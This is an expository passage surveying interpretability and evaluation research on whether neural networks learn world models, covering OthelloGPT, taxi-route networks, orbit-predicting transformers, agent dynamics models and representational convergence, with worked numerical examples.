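To know which moves are legal, a player needs the rules as well as a correct board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the rules in the network's individual neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicted its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Under a typical rule, a neuron is active when one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own. This is one of the patterns that make a move to the empty square legal.

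The researchers then switched off the neurons for one such pattern and compared positions where that pattern made a square legal with positions where a different pattern did. For squares away from the centre, the network's probability for the legal move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group of positions and 8% of the second. The neurons therefore contribute to the patterns that their trees describe. But in most cases the network still gave the legal move a substantial probability, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

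These results suggest that Othello-GPT finds legal moves partly by checking a large collection of local patterns. A programmer would probably write one general procedure for all squares and directions. Both methods can give the same answers on ordinary games, but the collection may lack patterns that were rare in training.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, which is a stricter test than checking its top prediction. The total rose through the game and reached 7.1% by move 58. Nanda and colleagues found that, also late in the game, the network often computed legal moves before it computed the board state, though the two findings may be unrelated.

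Cao and colleagues also gave the network games containing an illegal move, which its training data never included. They distinguished between moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and identify the kind of violation. A simpler detector, which used no labels, measured the distance between successive hidden states and flagged moves for which it was smaller than usual. Its AUC was about 0.68, or 0.75 when it used the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the hidden states. Illegal moves can therefore be detected from the hidden states, but detecting them is much harder without labels.

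### Several sets of rules in one network

General-purpose models learn from data generated by many processes. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied a small version of this by training networks on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the tokens, so the token for one square stands for another square.

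The networks learned both games in each mixture almost perfectly, and mostly used one representation of the board for both. Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of a variant's board nearly as well as directions from the variant's own probe. The probe directions for ordinary Othello and the scrambled game had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03, but the best rotation raised it to 0.98. Random directions rotated in the same way reached 0.68. At every layer except the last, one rotation also converted the hidden states for ordinary games into ones from which the network correctly predicted scrambled moves.

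A shared board causes a difficulty when a list of moves is legal in two games but leads to different boards. If s is the list, the best prediction for the next move x is

P(x|s) = P(game 1|s)·P(x|board 1) + P(game 2|s)·P(x|board 2).

When the games differed only in which discs change colour, the network's representations of a square differed between the games roughly in proportion to how often the square's contents differed between the two boards. A small group of components around layers 4 and 5 carried information about which game was in progress. On ambiguous lists, 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one game went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. The researchers could raise that share to 68% or lower it to 1% by changing those components.

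The network didn't keep track of both boards when the second game was the one in which discs disappear. Random games of that kind soon contain moves that ordinary Othello forbids. Of 20 million such games, only about 19 could still have come from either game after ten moves. On longer ambiguous move lists, probes at layer 5 were about 99% accurate for ordinary Othello and 67% accurate for the other game. An ideal observer would also be nearly certain by then that the game was ordinary Othello, so tracking the other board would do almost nothing to reduce the loss.

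### Taxi routes and the map they imply

These studies all look inside the network. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judged networks only by their predictions and got a much less favourable result. They turned records of Manhattan taxi rides into turn-by-turn directions on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their hidden states also appeared to encode the taxi's location.

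The paper proves that a model has recovered the rules of its world if, in every state, it predicts all the legal next tokens and no illegal ones. But predictions that are almost always legal guarantee very little. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a column is a legal move until it is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are seldom full.

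Longer continuations reveal the problem. If column 1 has one free space on one board and two on another, both boards allow the move "1", but only the second allows "1, 1". The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that if the description of such a system contains no redundant states, then for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal in only one of them. Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this theorem. They counted a continuation as allowed if the model gives every token in it more than a small minimum probability.

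The compression test uses two routes that end at the same place, and a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two routes that end at different places. Suppose the true map allows ten shortest continuations from the first place but not from the second. If the model also allows four of them after the first route but not after the second, its recall is 0.4. If the model distinguishes the two places by eight continuations, and four of those distinctions are correct, its precision is 0.5.

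The taxi networks did badly on these tests. The researchers also reconstructed the street map that best fitted each network's predictions, and these maps contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. This makes it more likely that the detour failures described at the start of the report came at least partly from poor internal maps, not just from poor use of good ones.

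Some of the errors may arise because drivers following the shortest route never take most legal turns. A network that rules those turns out is modelling its data correctly. This explains errors on the compression test less well, because the best route to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached its current corner.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same tests, but the one trained on championship games failed. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the championship network treated the same board differently depending on how the game had reached it. It also produced mostly invalid games when even a few of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The nonlinear probes from 2022 had already recovered the board less accurately from this network, with an error rate of at least 9.4%. Championship games are less varied because experts mostly repeat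 good moves, but the championship set was also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity.

Work on planning suggests that variety in the training data is part of the explanation. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 9 billion weights on plans for tasks such as stacking blocks. Models trained on random sequences of valid actions that covered many states generally recovered the rules better than models trained on optimal plans. As with the early Pythia checkpoints, a linear probe on some of these models could separate valid actions from invalid ones even though the model's own probabilities separated them poorly.

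### What a network carries over to a new task

If a network has learned the state of a world, that state should help it learn other things about the world from a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on a small sample of labelled inputs. They repeated this many times, with new labels and a new copy each time, and looked at how the copies labelled other inputs.

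Suppose the move lists x₁ and x₂ lead to board A, while x₃ and x₄ lead to board B. Four copies of a network, each fine-tuned on different random labels, might give these answers:

| Copy | x₁ (board A) | x₂ (board A) | x₃ (board B) | x₄ (board B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score for respecting states is the share of same-board pairs that get the same answer. There are two such pairs per copy, or eight in all, and six get the same answer, so the score is 0.75. The score for distinguishing states is the share of different-board pairs that get different answers. Eight of those sixteen pairs do, so this score is 0.5.

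A network that relied entirely on the board would score 1 for respecting states but only about 0.5 for distinguishing them, because two random labels agree half the time. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect on both. Researchers need both scores because a network that gave every input the same answer would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any.

Vafa and colleagues used the test on a lattice, a line of positions along which an agent steps left or right or stays put. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher on shorter lines.

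After fine-tuning on small samples, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating two routes to the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights and was fine-tuned on the same samples scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not improve the first score, and it lowered the second.

The researchers found a partial explanation in the training objective. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and the networks gave two boards the same label more often when their legal moves matched. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, its incorrect boards often had exactly the right legal moves. Training a network to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish such boards, except where the difference affects later moves.

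A network can do badly on this test even when a linear probe can read the board from its hidden state almost perfectly, because the hidden state can also contain much else, such as the order of the moves. A probe trained on many games learns to ignore these other features, but a network fine-tuned on 100 examples may not, especially if they account for more of the variance than the board does. The test also covered a narrow part of the game, since its 210 openings all consisted of the same ten moves in different orders. The two kinds of result are compatible because a network can represent the board accurately and use it to predict moves, yet not rely on it when learning something new.

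Networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also did better when fine-tuned to predict simple properties of the board, such as which colour had more discs.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to falling objects and the tides. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next bin. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

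For this experiment, the inductive bias probe used numerical functions of the true state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Fine-tuned copies of the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives its size as

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

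where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

They applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. It returned a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems. Two of them were

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five formulas didn't include the distance. When the researchers instead gave a simple predictor the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law for every sample.

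The network couldn't have worked out the force from the positions alone, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit when the sun is far heavier. The researchers allowed for this by including the true force at two moments of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses. The formula for that network, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, so the missing information about mass is unlikely to explain the whole failure.

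### Position bins, noise and a short memory

Liu and colleagues, whose sine-wave experiments showed that finer bins need more data, investigated why the orbit network failed. A linear function could predict a bin's position from the published network's embedding of that bin with an R² of only 0.86. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit using these predicted positions, it broke up into four blurred clouds.

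Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map can't compute distances, and so can't compute gravity. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the embeddings are only the network's first step, and the map might be nonlinear or become more accurate in later layers. A network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must have some precise way of handling them.

One solution is to give the network the coordinates themselves instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when a network predicts many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions. A small error changes the next input, which causes a larger error, and the predicted planet may end up crashing into the sun or flying away. They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that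 the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. The loss was

L = Σ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²,

where rᵢ is the true position at step i, f is the network, εᵢ is Gaussian noise and σ is its size. With the best amount of noise, networks that used coordinates made more accurate predictions than networks that used bins, whatever the amount of training data.

Even so, Newton's forces didn't appear until the researchers also shortened the network's memory. By Newton's laws, the next position depends on only the last two. For a short time step Δt, it is approximately

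r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt²·GM·r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. With GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, as in these experiments, the pull moves a planet at distance 1 by 0.04 towards the sun, and a planet at distance 2 by 0.01.

When the network could attend to only two positions, linear probes recovered the size and components of the force with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 when it could attend to 100. Probes for the shape of the orbit, such as the lengths of the ellipse's axes, did better with the longer memory, reaching an R² of about 0.998 compared with 0.9 for the shorter one. The researchers call the short-memory network Newtonian and the long-memory network Keplerian. These labels somewhat oversimplify the result, because each network also seems to have contained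 a good deal of information about the other description, which probes recovered with an R² of about 0.9.

The high score for the force also needs a baseline. The equation above can be rearranged to give the force as a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. A network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two has those two in its input and the next one in its output, so a linear probe could recover the components of the force without finding a separate step that computes gravity. The size of the force is a better test because it isn't a weighted sum of positions.

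Liu and colleagues' results explain the earlier failure more than they refute it. Their networks with a long memory still failed to represent forces precisely after they fixed the problems with bins and accumulated errors. Their work does refute the stronger claim that an ordinary transformer can't learn to represent forces at all. But they chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The long memory gave more accurate predictions, so a developer who judged the networks by their predictions would have chosen the one that represents ellipses.

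A network that represents these orbits as ellipses has learned something true about the data, but that knowledge would be less useful if, for example, a second star passed by. The training objective doesn't reward a more general description unless the data include cases where that description predicts better.

The short memory is also untested on the original data. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, whereas in the earlier experiment the masses ranged from half to five times our sun's. Two positions are enough to calculate where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its sun pulls on it. The earlier data also used two different time steps. A token at the start of each sequence showed which one applied, but a short memory would soon lose that token. A memory of three positions could solve both problems for planets that move only a short way between observations,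 because the mass and the time step enter the equation only through the product GM·Δt², which can be calculated from three positions. Researchers could train a network with such a memory on the original data and check whether symbolic regression then recovers Newton's law.

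## Whether agents' world models follow the true dynamics

The Othello and orbit networks predicted sequences that they couldn't influence. An agent chooses actions, so its world model also has to predict what each action would do. A common design has two parts. An encoder h turns the observations and actions so far into a hidden state z, and a dynamics model f̂ predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the chosen action a:

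zₜ = h(observations up to t, actions before t)
ẑₜ₊₁ = f̂(zₜ, aₜ).

The agent can compare plans before acting by applying f̂ repeatedly to produce a chain of predictions, called a rollout. Other agents have no explicit dynamics model and only learn which actions work. A recent theorem implies that even these agents must have learned how their environment behaves if they are good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

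### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved the theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

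The proof recovers the transition probabilities by giving the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a robot that pushes a stiff door opens it 30% of the time. The robot has to push the door ten times, and its first action commits it to opening the door either at most r times or more than r times. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so an optimal robot chooses "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. We can infer from this switch that the median number of successes is three, so the probability of opening the door is about 0.3. More pushes give a more precise estimate.

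If p is the true probability of a transition and p̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068. With the same n and δ, the bound for a rare transition with p = 0.001 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may have almost no information about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can't learn anything useful about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

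The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the length of the goals the agent could handle well on average.

The theorem concerns the agent's policy, its choice of action for every goal and history, so a lookup table with the right response to every goal would also satisfy it. A network's hidden states must contain the information in some form, because they produce the policy, but the theorem doesn't show where the information is, how the network encodes it or whether the agent plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem on causal models.

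*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and can't see the full state. The extension holds even if all states look identical to the agent, because the goals refer to true states and have no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can achieve them as well as possible by moving at random, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. It only has to know which of the two options is more likely. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. The extension is therefore weak evidence that an agent that sees only images infers the parts of the state that the images don't show.

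### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined the dynamics models themselves. They call a world model faithful if, once it has seen enough observations, it meets two conditions:

- The predicted hidden state is the one that the encoder computes after the real step, so f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁.
- Two different states of the environment never have the same hidden state.

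The second condition rules out an encoder that gives every observation the same hidden state, but it also requires the model to keep details that don't matter for the task. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead try to keep only what the task requires.

To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider encode the start of a recorded episode and apply the dynamics model H times, using the recorded actions but no further observations. They then compare the predicted hidden state with the one that the encoder computes from the real observations. Latent rollout consistency is

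LRC(H) = R²(h(observations up to H, actions before H), ẑ_H).

The score gives more weight to components of the hidden state that vary more, so an important variable that accounts for little of the variance has little effect. For the second condition, the researchers use nonlinear probes to read the true state from the hidden state.

Three artificial cases show why probes alone are not enough. In each, a planner that starts with the true simulator as its model controls CartPole, a task in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. In the first case, the researchers gave the planner the exact state but added noise to the simulator's predictions. Reward and LRC fell together, but probes still had an R² of 1 because they test only whether the present state is readable. In the second, the researchers also scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear function. A linear probe did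 badly even without noise, although no information was missing, and reward again followed LRC. In the third, the predictions were exact but the encoder was noisy. LRC fell sharply while probes still did well and reward could stay high, so a low LRC doesn't always mean that the agent will fail.

### High reward with poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards, as DreamerV3 does, but doesn't reconstruct its observations. LeWM learns only to predict its next hidden state, and it constrains the distribution of hidden states in the same way as LeJEPA. LeJEPA's guarantee for Gaussian worlds doesn't cover a pole that can turn full circle. The tasks were CartPole, swinging up a pendulum, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. Each model received either the true positions and velocities or only images.

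On CartPole, TD-MPC2 had an LRC of 0.97 after ten steps when it received the true state, but 0.30 when it received three successive images. Its reward was high in both cases. The mismatch between reward and LRC was clearest in a version that received one image and the true velocities. Its reward was 865 out of about 1,000, close to the 878 of the version with the true state, but its LRC after 30 steps was only 0.05.

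LRC may exaggerate these failures somewhat. Most of the image-based models scored better than on LRC when the researchers used probes to translate the predicted hidden states into physical quantities, but high reward still occurred alongside inaccurate rollouts. Testing on random actions doesn't explain the results, because LRC was no higher on episodes generated by each agent's own controller, except for image-based LeWM on Reacher.

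Part of the difficulty with images is that a single image doesn't show velocity. When TD-MPC2 was given the true state on CartPole, the probes' average error for velocity was 1.2% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled data. The figure was 11.5% with three images and about 130% with one. Giving the encoder the true velocities along with three images raised TD-MPC2's LRC after ten steps from 0.30 to 0.81. It didn't help DreamerV3, possibly because of where the velocities entered the network.

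Missing information can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers passed the true state through an invertible nonlinear function before giving it to LeWM. The input still contained all the information in the state, yet LRC and reward both fell as the function became more complex. LeWM solved the task only when given the unaltered state or the output of the simplest function.

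Good short-term predictions don't guarantee high reward either. Given one image and the true velocities, LeWM had an LRC of 0.94 after 30 steps but a reward of only 195. Swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps, and LeWM has no learned estimate of what happens afterwards. TD-MPC2's normal controller plans only three steps ahead, but it then relies on a value function, a network that estimates the future reward from a given state.

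Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested how much TD-MPC2 depended on these other parts by removing the ones that predict reward, estimate value and propose actions. They kept the dynamics model, used a probe to read the predicted states, and chose the actions whose predicted states came closest to the goal. With the true state as input and a long enough planning horizon, the reward was still about 900 on the Pendulum and CartPole swing-up tasks. With images, it levelled off at about 550 for Pendulum and 400 for CartPole. The removed parts had therefore compensated for poor predictions, although errors in the probe's readings may explain some of the drop. Both versions solved Reacher, where looking one step ahead was enough.

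The researchers also tested a published TD-MPC2 model with 317 million weights that had been trained on 30 tasks together. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On most of the tasks with a simulated walker, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero. The model received true states instead of images, so image input can't explain the low LRC. LRC tended to be lower for bodies whose state takes more numbers to describe.

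### A comparison with a memoriser

A dynamics model could make decent short-term predictions by recalling similar episodes. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared a memoriser with 35 TD-MPC2 models of a pendulum, covering seven training settings with five random seeds each. The memoriser finds the recorded observation most similar to the current one, predicts the outcome that followed it, and repeats from there.

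The score compares the predicted path with the true one using the Fréchet distance. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk the whole of one path and a dog the whole of the other, with neither turning back. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting that the pendulum won't move. In the standard setting, the trained models averaged 0.58 after ten steps, compared with 0.28 for the memoriser.

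The models beat the memoriser by a statistically significant margin in two of the seven settings after five steps and in six after ten. After 25 steps, the memoriser scored below zero, so the models were compared with a prediction of no movement instead, and they didn't significantly beat it in any setting. The Fréchet distance also doesn't penalise errors of timing, so a model can score well even if its pendulum swings too slowly. A score of 0.58 after ten steps is about the same as that of simulators with substantially altered gravity, damping and motor strength.

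Francisco and colleagues then changed part of the hidden state, as though someone had nudged the pendulum, and compared the predicted effect with the simulator's. If Δy is the true effect and Δŷ the predicted one, the relative error is approximately

‖Δŷ − Δy‖/‖Δy‖.

Predicting that the nudge has no effect gives an error of 1. The models' average error ranged from 0.84 to 1.05 after five steps, from 1.29 to 1.61 after ten, and from 1.73 to 2.27 after 25, so at the two longer horizons they did worse than predicting no effect. However, the test used unusually high speeds that the researchers had kept out of the training data. It also used a linear map from hidden states to observations, which would miss dynamics that the network encodes nonlinearly.

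### How long a correction lasts

A rollout can go wrong because it starts from an inaccurate state or because the dynamics model introduces errors into an accurate one. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated this by correcting a model's internal state once and then letting it continue alone. To make the correction, they replaced some of the model's activations with those it computes from the real observation at that moment. They then compared its later predictions with those of an unedited copy.

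In one example from the platform game CoinRun, the edit raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so the benefit had shrunk from 24 percentage points to 9. Some of the decline may be unavoidable, since new terrain comes into view as the player moves.

The study tested three models on three tasks. Correcting the state improved the average quality of the next eight predictions in all nine combinations, so inaccurate states were part of the problem. In five combinations, the average benefit shrank as the rollout went on. The dynamics therefore don't always preserve a correction, even one the model itself computed from real observations.

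Yao and colleagues also tried ten editing methods that had to infer the correction without seeing the real observation. The best method did worse than the real correction in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. In 25 of the 90 tests, one for each method in each combination, the method improved predictions on the data used to tune it but worsened them on new data. Training one method on the next four predictions, instead of the edited one, improved its effect late in the rollout in six of the nine combinations.

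Which part of the model carried the correction forward depended on the architecture. The researchers found this by resetting one component at a time to its unedited value. In DIAMOND, which generates each frame from the previous four, most of the effect travelled through the newest frame. In DreamerV3 it travelled through the recurrent memory, and in STORM, a transformer-based model, through both the current hidden state and the stored history. Probing or editing only one of these components can miss what determines later predictions.

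### How the theorem and the measurements can both be right

The theorem applies to an agent that is competent at many long goals in one environment. Most of the agents with poor rollouts had learned only one task. The model trained on 30 tasks controlled 11 kinds of body, so it learned fewer than three tasks per body on average.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) quantifies how little information about the environment a single task can require. If all possible transition probabilities are initially considered equally likely, learning which policy maximizes a given reward provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore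 be optimal for one reward and leave nearly all of the dynamics undetermined.

The theorem also covers the whole policy, while LRC tests one component. An agent could have a poor dynamics model and still encode the dynamics in its value function. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show how in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. Let Q(s, a, g) be the future reward that an agent expects for goal g if it takes action a in state s. Then

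Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′|s, a)·[r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, r is the immediate reward, V is the value of continuing from s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If Q, r and V are known, each goal gives one equation for the unknown probabilities P.

One equation is often not enough to determine the transition probabilities. Suppose an action can lead to three states, and the term in square brackets is 1, 0.5 and 0 for them respectively. A Q of 0.5 fits both an action that always leads to the second state and one that leads to the first or third with equal probability. A second goal for which only the second state has value would distinguish them, because its Q would be positive for the first action and zero for the other. As with supervision rank, how much can be recovered depends on the number of independent targets.

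Letcher and colleagues extracted a model of the dynamics from agents trained on Reacher with only four goals, all fingertip positions. The agents' estimates of Q were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted dynamics was only 0.00012. Planning with the extracted model also nearly matched the best possible performance at reaching a target velocity, which the agents had never been trained to do. Four goals are fewer than the theory requires for this task, so some of the accuracy may come from the inductive bias of the network used for the extraction.

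Letcher and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.98 between an agent's reward and the error of its extracted model across networks of different sizes. They compared agents on one set of goals and extracted the dynamics from the agents' value functions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found a near-zero correlation, but they compared different tasks for a single agent and tested its dynamics model, so the two results don't contradict each other.

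A model can also be accurate for some purposes but not others. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes predicting what will happen if the agent follows its own policy from predicting what would happen if it acted differently. An agent that has mastered a task may only need to predict the results of its own policy. This probably isn't the main reason the rollouts were poor, though, because they were usually no better when predicting the agents' own behaviour than when predicting other behaviour.

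Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that their agents' value and policy networks may contain knowledge that the dynamics models lack. Their experiment with TD-MPC2 shows that these networks compensate for poor rollouts, but a value function can do that by storing only which situations are promising. Extracting a model from the value function would help separate the two explanations, but Letcher and colleagues' method doesn't yet cover agents that see only part of the state, including those trained on images.

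## Whether different networks arrive at the same representation

Researchers can check whether separately trained networks represent the same inputs in similar ways, even when they have no record of the true state behind the data, as with photographs or ordinary text. Networks that have all learned the structure of the same world should agree. But two networks can predict almost perfectly and still have unrelated hidden states, and agreement can also have other causes.

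### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposedly recovering the things that cast them.

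Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to arrive at the same representation. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Finally, networks that could fit the data in many ways tend towards the simplest fit, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this simplicity bias strengthens with network size.

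They also prove convergence for an idealised world. It consists of a sequence of separate events, and every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, fully identifies its event. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. At the optimum, the dot product of two hidden states equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

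which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. For example, if 40% of a clinic's photographs show a ruler, 50% show a malignant lesion and 30% show both, the PMI of ruler and malignancy is ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. Describing the events in words instead of photographing them doesn't change how often they occur together, so an image network and a text network end up with the same dot products.

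Real observations capture only some of the information about the world. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that representations of two kinds of input can converge only as far as the inputs share information. In line with this, the representations in language models matched those in vision models better when the captions were more detailed.

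Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could solve the most tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representation matched those of the vision models. But the score for this match reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement.

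### Two similarity measures and five pictures

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the overall geometry of two representations. Let X and Y be tables of two networks' hidden states for the same inputs, with one row per input and each column shifted to have an average of zero. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one representation is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

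The score of 0.16 comes from mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN), a local measure. For each input, mKNN finds the k inputs with the closest hidden states in each network and calculates the share that both networks have in common. The score is the average of this share over all inputs.

In the following example, each network represents five pictures as positions on a line, and k is 2.

| Picture | Position, network 1 | Position, network 2 | Neighbours, network 1 | Neighbours, network 2 | Shared |
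|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | B, C | B, C | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | A, C | A, C | 2 |
| C | 3 | 7 | A, B | D, E | 0 |
| D | 7 | 8 | C, E | C, E | 2 |
| E | 12 | 11 | C, D | C, D | 2 |

The networks share 8 of 10 neighbours, so mKNN is 0.8. When a hidden state is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions, which is 0.86 here. Moving E from 12 to 8 in network 1 doesn't change any picture's neighbours, so mKNN stays at 0.8, but CKA rises to 0.89.

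Unrelated networks also share some neighbours by chance. The expected share is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, which is 0.5 in this example. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours and 1,024 pictures, which gives about 0.01. A score of 0.16 means that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their 10 neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. This is clear evidence of some agreement, although most of the neighbours differed.

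### Scores that rise with network size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width, the number of entries in a hidden state. The paper's formula for chance overlap implies that two unrelated networks of width d have a CKA similarity score of roughly d/(n + d) on n inputs, if the entries in their hidden states are independent and have equal variance. With 1,024 inputs, the score is 0.2 for a width of 256 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. The effect is smaller in real networks, whose hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions.

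Depth has a similar effect, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give them 144 chances to find a high score, and two 48-layer networks give them 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recorded the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed and s is the real score, the calibrated score is

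(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a pair of small networks scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55, and a pair of large ones scores 0.85 with a threshold of 0.83. Their calibrated scores are 0.11 and 0.12, so the apparent increase with size almost disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. Comparisons of video models with language models showed the same pattern. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, and they acknowledge that calibration can show a lack of evidence for global convergence without disproving it.

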